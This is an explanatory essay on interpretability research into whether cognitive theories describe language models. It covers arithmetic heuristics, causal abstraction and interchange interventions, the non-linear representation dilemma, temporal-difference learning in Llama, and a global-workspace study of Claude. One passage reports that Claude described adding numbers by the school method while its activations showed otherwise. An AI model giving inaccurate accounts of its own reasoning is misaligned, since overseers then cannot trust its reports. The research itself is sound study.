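*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found such rules in language models that do ordinary arithmetic. The researchers intervened on the activations to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic, then recorded which problems activated individual neurons in those parts and which answers those neurons made more probable. One neuron in layer 30, for instance, is active when the result is around 5. The number tokens it favours most are "5", "005" and "05", but the next few are "948", "891" and "349", which have no obvious connection with 5.

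The researchers sorted the neurons by the kind of rule each seemed to follow, such as responding when the result is in a certain range or has a certain pattern of digits. Together, these rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic prompts, and they were also the main source of accuracy early in training. The researchers concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method or a memorised table.

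An invented example shows how such rules can produce a correct sum. For 47 + 36, suppose one neuron supports every answer from 80 to 89, another every answer that ends in 3, and a third every answer below 100. Then 83 gets support from all three, while 82 and 93 get it from two and 113 from only one. No neuron adds 47 and 36, and no step corresponds to carrying a 1. If the neuron for answers ending in 3 stays inactive, the model may give an answer close to the right one but with the wrong last digit.

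"It adds the two numbers" is a good theory of the model's outputs as long as the model is accurate. But it doesn't explain how the model calculates or predict where it will go wrong. A theory that does both has to list the rules. There are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, so a list of 5,000 rules would be much shorter than a table of all the answers, and by Dennett's test it could count as a real pattern. But nobody could hold the list in mind, and it would not resemble a cognitive theory.

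It is hard to rule out a shorter theory. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a coil that goes round as the numbers increase, and proposed that the models add by a version of the Clock. This account and the one based on many separate rules may partly describe the same neurons. The response of a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 repeats every ten numbers, as it would if the neuron responded to one position on a circle with ten places. Rules that look unrelated when examined separately may therefore have a common source. The approximate sizes and last digits in Anthropic's trace of Claude's addition also resemble a few of these rules organised into two paths.

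If someone finds a shorter account, it will need the same tests as the long one. A formula for the helix, for example, would have to predict the model's errors at least as well as the list of rules does. If it didn't, it would describe the network as simpler than it is.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Physics offers a well-known case where prediction came before a short explanation. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is

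*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between the bodies and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance divides the force by four. The same law covers falling apples, tides and spacecraft.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very well. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The formulas made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems, though the true law is the same in all of them. The researchers concluded that the network behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks.

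The result is a warning against inferring a law from accurate predictions. But the network may still have had a short method for predicting orbits, because Newton's law is not the only one. If a planet moves 3 degrees a day around a circle, adding 3 degrees to its position each day predicts the orbit perfectly. This method is very short and doesn't involve force. It would give a network no basis for predicting force, so the network's answers about force might well fit no sensible formula.

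The formulas also describe the network's answers about force after extra training, not the steps by which it predicts positions. The network might use something equivalent to Newton's law to predict positions and fail to apply it to the question about force. That would be odd, since the law makes the force easy to calculate, but ruling it out would require evidence from the network's activations. The experiment does show that the network did not apply Newton's law to a task where it would have helped, whereas a theory that describes the network as understanding gravity should predict that it would.

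Cognitive theories of language models could be tested in the same way. If a model really had a utility for each outcome, it should need only a little training to do well on a new task that depends on those utilities. If it had instead learned a separate rule for forced choices, it would have to learn the new task almost from scratch.

### Explanatory optimism

People who try to explain networks usually assume that humans can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises, that is, when it uses regularities in its training data to handle new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if it is false.

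One argument that a short theory of a network should exist starts with the training data. The world has structure, defined as whatever allows a shorter description, so data about the world has it too. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. A network that does well on new data must have picked up some of this structure, so it should contain something that researchers can describe more briefly than by listing all its outputs.

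That part of the argument is convincing, but a short description isn't always one that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The optimist also has to assume that the structure in a network takes a form people can understand. The networks that do modular addition support this assumption, because mathematicians can follow both proposed methods. But most of the evidence comes from small networks like these, and Zhong and colleagues could not explain many of the ones they trained.

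The principle also has a limited scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on bags of faulty heuristics. A language model has learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra and that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, and no rule would let anyone work out one from the other. A full account of what the model has learned would have to list such facts. A model built in a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R may also contain thousands of facts, but its users can still explain its behaviour with a short account of how it stores and retrieves them. Optimism about explaining a language model could likewise be limited to its procedures.

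Researchers can check how well a short theory does by comparing theories of different lengths. Suppose ten rules match 95% of a model's answers on new inputs, and a thousand rules match 96%. The ten rules then explain most of the model's behavior on those inputs. If ten rules match 30%, and each additional hundred rules add only a few percentage points, the model probably has no short theory of that kind, though someone might still find a short theory that uses different concepts.

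Expecting a cognitive theory to explain a network takes more optimism than the principle does, because the network's structure must be simple enough to understand and also take the form of goals, beliefs, memories or something similar. A network that adds numbers by finding a midpoint inside a circle satisfies the principle, but no psychologist would have suggested that method from studying how people add.

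### Whether human concepts suit a network

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words are not enough to explain AI systems. Human words stand for concepts that are useful to humans, and a network may divide up the world differently. An explanation in ordinary words may therefore be slightly wrong throughout, in ways that are hard to notice. They suggest creating new words for machine concepts that people lack, and for human concepts that people want to convey to machines more precisely.

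They also tested the idea by adding a new token to a language model's vocabulary and training only that token's vector. One such word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. Both words stand for ideas that people already had, so the experiment is better evidence that researchers can teach a model a word than that they can learn one from it. Ayonrinde has separately proposed ways to teach people the concepts that machines use.

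The natural reply is that language models learn from human writing. If a customer's letter is getting angrier, a model that represents the customer's anger can better predict the next sentence. Representing what a character in a story believes, or how polite a speaker is trying to be, helps in the same way. Human concepts are therefore a much more reasonable first guess for a language model than for a network trained on orbits. Steering supports this reply, since it works for human concepts such as truthfulness and refusal.

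Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in schools, but this account did not match the trace of its activations. The features in that trace still had names that anyone can understand. In this case, human words described what the model represented quite well, but human accounts of its procedure were much less reliable.

Researchers may need more new words as developers rely more on training that rewards correct answers, because such training doesn't require a model to reach those answers the way a human writer would. Researchers would need to test each new word on held-out examples, just as they need to test existing ones.

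## Matching a theory's variables to a network's internal states

Zhong and colleagues could compare the Clock with the Pizza because they looked at more than the networks' answers. Causal abstraction makes this kind of comparison a general test. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a complicated one, such as a neural network, if matching changes to the two have matching effects. If a cognitive theory is a causal abstraction of a language model, the theory's variables correspond to something in the model's activations, which is what Kaplan and Craver require of an explanation.

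### Swapping a stored sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the test with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One theory is that the network adds *x* and *y*, stores the result, and then adds *z*. A rival theory is that it adds *y* and *z* first. Both theories predict the same total for every ordinary input, because the order of addition doesn't affect it.

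An interchange intervention can tell them apart. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and saves the activations from the source run. The researcher then runs the base again, replaces some of its activations with the saved ones, and lets the network finish. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source is (4, 5, 7), which adds up to 16. The answer depends on what the replaced activations hold:

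| Content of the replaced activations | Value from the source | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | none | 6 |
| *x* + *y* | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| *x* + *z* | 11 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 16 | 16 |

An answer of 12 would be good evidence for the first theory. Because 12 is wrong for both inputs, the network couldn't have produced it by ignoring the swap or by copying the source's answer.

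But one pair of inputs is not enough, because this pair can't distinguish *y* + *z* from *x* + *z*. Both give 13. With (4, 6, 8) as the source, swapping *x* + *y* gives 13, *y* + *z* gives 15 and *x* + *z* gives 14. The network would also answer 12 in the original example if the replaced activations held *x* and *y* separately, because it would add the swapped-in 4 and 5 to 3 later. To rule this out, the researcher can look for a smaller group of activations that carries *x* alone. Swapping that group should give 4 + 2 + 3, or 9.

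### The map and the score

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the relation in general. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. For example, the first theory of addition is a causal model whose variables are *x*, *y*, *z*, a stored sum and a total. A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for every number it computes.

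A map between the two models assigns each of the theory's variables a group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that converts the group's values into a value of the theory's variable. The map leaves out any remaining network variables. The theory is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then making it in the theory.

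A map from a network's internal states to a theory's variables may merge states that have the same effect. Geiger and colleagues mention a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that a target's crimson colour made the bird peck, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. A good theory of a network should likewise treat two patterns of activation as the same if the difference between them doesn't affect what the network does next.

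Real networks rarely match a theory perfectly, so researchers use a score called interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For *N* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

IIA = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[*L*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*)]

*L* is the network's answer after the swap, and *H* is the answer the theory predicts. The bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. If they match for 940 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 94%. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing, and the score measures only how well the theory predicts the network's ordinary answers.

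Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs are identical or both are different. The theory checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results. The answer is "false" for both the base input "triangle, triangle, triangle, square" and the source input "square, triangle, triangle, triangle", because each has one identical pair and one different pair. If the base's stored result for the first pair is replaced with the source's, both pairs count as different and the answer should become "true". Geiger and colleagues chose a small network's weights by hand so that it would follow this theory. With three kinds of shape, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and the network responds to every swap as the theory predicts.

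The same test could apply to the theory of politeness. In the invented cake example, a speaker who mostly cares about informing calls a one-star cake "terrible", while a more balanced speaker calls it "not amazing". The base prompt would have the frank speaker and a one-star cake, and the source prompt would have the balanced speaker and a five-star cake, which would probably get "amazing". If some activations hold the weights on the speaker's goals, replacing the base's activations with the source's should make the model output "not amazing", which it would not produce for either prompt alone. Murthy and colleagues did not run such a test.

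*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that interchange interventions test a weaker relation than the full definition requires, because they only use states that arise from actual inputs. This restriction is reasonable because an arbitrary pattern of activations may put the network in a state it never reaches in use, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works. For large language models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate abstraction as the realistic aim.

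### Probes

Another way to look for a variable inside a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the activations. Suppose a probe predicts *x* + *y* from the fifth layer with 99% accuracy. This shows that the layer contains information about the sum, but *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* notes that a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the network's output. For example, a network might compute both *x* + *y* and *y* + *z* but use only *y* + *z* to get its answer. Probes would find both sums, but swapping in the value of *x* + *y* from another input would not change the answer.

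A probe may also perform some of the computation itself. If the fifth layer holds *x* and *y* separately, the probe can learn to add them, and the researcher may then attribute the probe's addition to the network.

### Searching for the map

Researchers can't try every group of neurons in a language model, and a variable may not have its own neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, as a point in a plane rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs 1 if both numbers are 1, and 0 otherwise.

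1. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the two neurons hold 0.94 and −0.34. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, they hold 0.34 and 0.94.
2. Swapping *a* from the first input into the second should make both numbers 1 and change the answer to 1.
3. Copying only the first neuron gives 0.94 and 0.94. This corresponds to 0.56 for *a* and 1.20 for *b*, so the answer is still 0.
4. If the researcher undoes the rotation, copies *a* and rotates the point back, the neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60, and the network answers 1.

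Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns one. It sets aside some of the rotated coordinates for the theory's variable, swaps their values between many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the rotation to make the answers that the theory predicts more probable. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then calculates IIA on new pairs.

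*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It used a 256-dimensional part of the activations and considered five possibilities for what the model had summed by each layer: nothing, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used a similar search to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, which repeat like the months of the year, and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition.

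### Temporal-difference learning in Llama

Apart from experiments on a mental workspace, one of the clearest attempts to find a cognitive theory inside a language model concerns learning from rewards. According to the theory of temporal-difference (TD) learning, an agent keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how good it is to take action *a* in situation *s*. After acting, it compares this estimate with the reward *r* plus the value of the best action in the new situation, *s*′. The difference is the TD error:

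δ = *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The agent then adds α · δ to its old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The method is standard in machine learning, and neuroscientists have linked similar signals to dopamine in several species.

Suppose an agent values going left at 5. It goes left, gets no reward, and reaches a state where the best action is worth 8. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the error is 0 + 7.2 − 5 = 2.2 and the estimate rises to 6.1. An agent that considers only immediate rewards has a γ of 0, so its error is −5 and its estimate falls to 2.5.

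Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a simplified two-step task. Llama went left or right to reach one of two places, then left or right again to get a reward. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven. It did better than chance and often found the best route, but a version with 8 billion parameters did not. The researchers fitted three theories to the larger model's choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Temporal difference learning scored 2,729, a learner that considers only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a theory that Llama repeats earlier choices scored 5,745, worse than chance.

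This is a fit to behaviour, as in the politeness study, but Demircan and colleagues then searched the activations. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one for each of Llama's 80 layers and looked for features that correlated with the fitted theory's TD error. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. When they changed the rewards or the routes partway through a run, this feature jumped at surprising events, as a TD error should.

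A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature accounts for about a third of the variation in the error. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the best match from all the features in 80 layers. The interventions are better evidence. When they set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama played significantly worse and its choices looked less like a TD learner's. Setting the feature with the weakest correlation to zero did not make its choices less like a TD learner's. The researchers ran similar tests on two other tasks:

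| Task | Correlation with the TD error | Effect of switching the features off |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a route to a reward | 0.58 for one feature | Worse play |
| Predict the moves of a TD learner in a 5 × 5 grid | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Worse predictions |
| Predict the next name in a random walk among 15 linked names | 0.60 for one feature | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

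Each name in the random walk has about four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time, and the low accuracy on this task doesn't indicate failure. The task also allowed a comparison with a serious rival theory, in which the learner counts how often each name follows each other name. The rival theory's measure of surprise had a correlation of at most 0.18 with any feature.

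Copying a feature from one run into another is a better test of what it represents than switching it off, which mainly shows whether the network needs it. Suppose Llama's value estimates are 5 for left and 6 for right, and the learning rate α is 0.5. In the base run, choosing left gives a reward of 5, so the error is 0 and right is still the better choice. In the source run, choosing left gives a reward of 9, so the error is 4. If the feature carries the TD error, copying it from the source run into the base run should raise the value of left to 7, and Llama should choose left next time.

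The two-step results also don't exclude a rival explanation. Llama has the whole history of choices and rewards in its prompt, so it could recalculate the average payoff of each route every time it chooses. Such a model would also respond to an unexpected reward, but without updating a stored estimate. Demircan and colleagues conclude that language models implement TD learning, which goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge that they don't know how Llama computes these features, that the match is imperfect, and that others should repeat the work on different models. Sun and colleagues later studied people's choices in the two-step task, so their work doesn't settle whether Llama updates a stored estimate.

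### 45,702 explanations of one network

Even a perfect score on interchange interventions may not single out one theory. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the usual tests on networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could compute "A or B" and "A and B" and check that only the former is true, or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and check whether either is true.

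They first took two such procedures and searched the network for groups of neurons that behaved like each procedure's intermediate results. They found 159 maps with a perfect IIA, including some for each procedure. Then they worked in the other direction and found 85 circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR without the rest of the network. On average, a circuit's neurons could be assigned logical operations in 535.8 ways consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. Together with the 159 maps, the network had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

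Méloux and colleagues found that as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from procedures. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one map, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

Many of these disagreements would not trouble a psychologist, because two maps that put the same procedure in different neurons differ only about where the steps happen. But both procedures passed, so the test also failed to identify the steps. XOR is an easy test to pass, because it has only four inputs (apart from some added noise) and two possible answers. There are only 16 pairs of base and source for each intermediate result, compared with a million for the addition of three numbers from 1 to 10. A network that has to do more may have fewer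 rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell with each added function, up to four functions. However, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do it. Physicists work with both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and predict the same results. But having several such explanations doesn't help someone who wants to know which steps the network takes.

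### Any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search looks only for rotations, which are linear: they can mix activations in fixed proportions but can't do much calculation. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task would then be an abstraction of any network, at least for interchange interventions, if five assumptions hold:

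1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron in each layer to spare.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about distinct activations almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding. They also cite evidence that language models can produce practically every token in their vocabularies.

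The theorem is true because a complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. Suppose a network adds *x* and *y* first, but a researcher wants to show that it adds *y* and *z* first. Because every input produces distinct activations, the map can identify the source input (4, 5, 7), calculate 5 + 7, and output 12 as the network's stored value. When the researcher swaps this 12 into the base run, the map only has to select activations that lead to the answer 13, and such activations exist. The network then passes the test for adding *y* and *z* first, even though it never computed *y* + *z*. Anderson's exact imitations relied on the same kind of translation.

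A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They started with the task of comparing two pairs and a network with 16 neurons per layer. With linear maps, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, as if the network no longer stored the results there. With a complicated map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

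They repeated the experiment on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In this task, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the next word should be "Juana". The theory has a single stored variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Complicated maps matched this theory with an IIA of 100% to untrained models of every size, although untrained models can't do the task. The maps could also match it to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network gets the answers right, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

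However, Sutter and colleagues could not train a map for every algorithm. In one theory of the comparison task, the network keeps a copy of the first item and works out the answer from it in one step. IIA for this theory stayed around 50% with every kind of map, the level expected from guessing. They think a larger map would have succeeded, because the information seems to be in the activations. Until someone trains one, the claim about any algorithm rests on the proof.

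Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but allowing any map lets them match the network to nearly anything.

### Simple maps, new inputs and untrained controls

The usual reply is to keep the map simple, and Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. When they tested the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at different stages of training, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task, while the most complicated map scored nearly 100% from the start. So the linear map's score could distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have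 learned part of the task too.

Some representations need more than one dimension. Language models, for instance, place the days of the week around a circle. A rotation can still isolate the circle by setting aside two coordinates for the plane it lies in. For variables that no rotation can isolate, researchers could report the IIA for maps of several sizes. If one theory reaches 95% with a linear map and its rival needs an eight-layer network to match that, the first is better supported, for much the same reason that LIME penalizes complicated surrogates. How much extra accuracy should justify a more complicated map is still a matter of judgement.

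Even a linear map can mislead, because replacing part of a network's activations can change its behaviour through a pathway that is normally inactive, as Makelov and colleagues found. Méloux and colleagues report one reply to this finding, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. That defence is fair if the aim is control, but making it means accepting that the explanation may not describe how the network works when nobody interferes.

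Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs guards against memorisation. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training sentences. The map had apparently learned about particular names instead of their order. The same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so it matters what is new about the inputs. For the network that adds, a researcher could train the map only on inputs without a 7 and then test it on (4, 5, 7).

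An untrained network with the same layers and neurons is a useful control because its IIA shows how well the map can do without any learning by the network. If a theory scores 98% on the trained network and 97% on the untrained one, the result is no evidence of what the network learned, but a score of 55% on the untrained one would mean that training made a difference. Researchers who use probes have a similar control, which measures how much a probe can memorise, and Arora and colleagues applied it to causal abstraction in 2024. The TD study could use an untrained Llama as a control too. If the best of all its features also had a correlation near 0.58 with the TD error, the match in layer 34 would be little evidence of what the trained model learned.

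Two theories of the same trained network might both score 95% on it and 50% on an untrained copy. To choose between them, researchers have to give each theory a map of the same complexity, train both maps on the same data, and compare them on pairs of inputs for which the theories predict different answers.

It would help to try the whole procedure on a network whose steps are already known. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to make such a network, by training it to respond to interchange interventions as a theory requires. Researchers could train one network to add *x* and *y* first and another to add *y* and *z* first, then check whether the procedure assigns the right theory to each.

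## Global workspace theory applied to a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic listed the properties that global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness, attributes to conscious information. They then looked for activations with those properties in the company's Claude models. A flexible enough map can match almost any theory to a network, but their map was linear, and they built it from ordinary text rather than from the tasks they tested.

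### The theory

People are unaware of most of what their brains do. They keep their balance and parse sentences without knowing how. Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists largely of specialised processes like these, which run quickly, side by side and mostly in isolation. To do something new, the processes have to share information through a global workspace, a store that holds very little at a time but broadcasts its contents to all of them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the theory further with Jean-Pierre Changeux, restate it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In their version, neurons with long fibres amplify one piece of information, keep it active and spread it across the cortex.

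According to the theory, being conscious of something just means having it in the workspace. Someone who smells smoke can say so, keep it in mind while looking for their shoes, infer that the toast is burning, and use the same information to decide whether to open a window or leave the house. They also stay upright without thinking about it. The theory therefore predicts that workspace contents can be put into words, held in mind deliberately, used in reasoning and reused for many purposes. It also predicts that automatic processes don't need workspace contents.

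Global workspace theory also makes predictions about the brain. The workspace has room for very little, which is why people absorbed in one task can miss a person in a gorilla suit. Information enters it suddenly, in a process called ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to notice, brain activity jumps to a sustained, widespread state. Activity from a weaker stimulus dies away, and a stimulus at the threshold sometimes produces ignition and sometimes doesn't.

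Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has every feature of the brain's global workspace. Nobody designed Claude with separate processors, and information goes through its layers once per token, without the loops that sustain activity in the brain. In Rosenbloom's terms, the brain's workspace is part of the architecture, whereas any workspace in Claude is variable content because training produced it.

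### The Jacobian lens

The first property on the list is that people can put workspace contents into words. Gurnee and colleagues used this property to find candidates with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how a small change in each input of a calculation would change each output.

1. They ran the model on a passage of text and recorded the activation vector at each layer and position.
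2. For each vector, they calculated how a small change in each of its numbers would change the vectors at the end of the network, both at that position and at later ones.
3. They averaged these tables over all positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, which gave one table per layer.

As a formula, the table for layer *l* is

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_end(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)]

where *h*ₗ(*t*) is the vector at layer *l* and position *t*, *h*_end(*t*′) is the vector at the end of the network at the same position or a later one, and E is the average. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this table and apply the model's own last step:

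lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ · *h*ₗ))

Here norm rescales the vector and *W* converts it into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Averaging across passages separates a general tendency from an effect specific to one passage. Suppose a small change in an activation raises the score of "spider" by 5 per unit in one passage and lowers it by 1 per unit in another. The average effect is 2 per unit. A direction that promotes "spider" in only one unusual passage would have an average effect near zero across many passages.

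An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*ₗ and applies the last step directly. It gives similar lists in late layers but mostly nonsense in earlier ones. Another, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and tends to list the answer too soon. On one question, the J-lens lists "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens lists "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth.)

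The lens also gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so enough of them could be combined to build practically any activation. The J-space therefore includes only activations that can be built by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Most activations are only partly inside the J-space, and the part inside never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

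The researchers tested what the J-space does by swapping concepts. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and 3 units of something unrelated, the swap gives it 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leaves the rest unchanged. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Report and reasoning

In the first experiment, researchers prompted Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Sonnet answered "Soccer", that word was high on the lens's list. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", Sonnet answered "Rugby". This is close to guaranteed, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words.

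A better test is whether a concept affects what the model says only when somebody asks about it. A user's message told the model that somebody might have planted a thought in it, and the researchers added the "lightning" vector to the activations for that message. The model named lightning when it had to say what it had detected, but not earlier in its reply.

The method's design explains less of the results in the reasoning experiments. In one, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's list at middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

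The "spider" vector might contain some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

They then tested whether the same information elsewhere in the activations would work as well. Without using the lens, they computed a vector for each concept by averaging activations on prompts about it and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, then swapped each part separately. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the report test and about 10–15% in the reasoning test.

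| What the researchers swapped | Report: new concept reached the top five answers | Reasoning: new answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of the effect behind the remainder's 28% in the reasoning test disappeared when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-space. The remainder therefore seems to work mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers, rather than by providing a second route to the answer, which would be a problem for the workspace interpretation. The results in the report column are less impressive because of how the lens selects its directions.

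Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence about intermediate steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens lists 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. On Sonnet, replacing 42 with 63 pushed the answer towards 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect depended on which step 63 replaced, so the swap wasn't just making the model say "63". However, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

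### Holding a concept in mind

To test deliberate control, the researchers told models to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When the researchers told the models to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The copied text showed no sign of either task. Without any such instruction, the lens almost never listed the target concept.

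A prompt that only mentions citrus fruits is a better baseline than one that leaves them out, and mentioning a concept worked almost as well as telling the model to concentrate on it. Much of the effect is therefore priming. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, as with people who try not to think of a white bear. Telling it that the concept was irrelevant made the concept appear much less often than a bare mention did, which is better evidence of control.

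In another control, the researchers showed Sonnet JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens's lists. A probe outside the J-space for detecting Python code hardly moved, though it did move for real Python code. The instruction therefore added the idea of Python without making the model process the code as Python, which is roughly what one would expect of imagining.

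### One concept, many uses

If the workspace broadcasts its contents, many processes should be able to use the same representation. The researchers made the same swap, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China", in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. They then tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength.

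The total combines subjects with very different results. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between numbers worked in none of 48. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or that the vectors for number words don't match its working representation of numbers. Either could be true, but the theory is harder to refute if its failures can be attributed to the lens.

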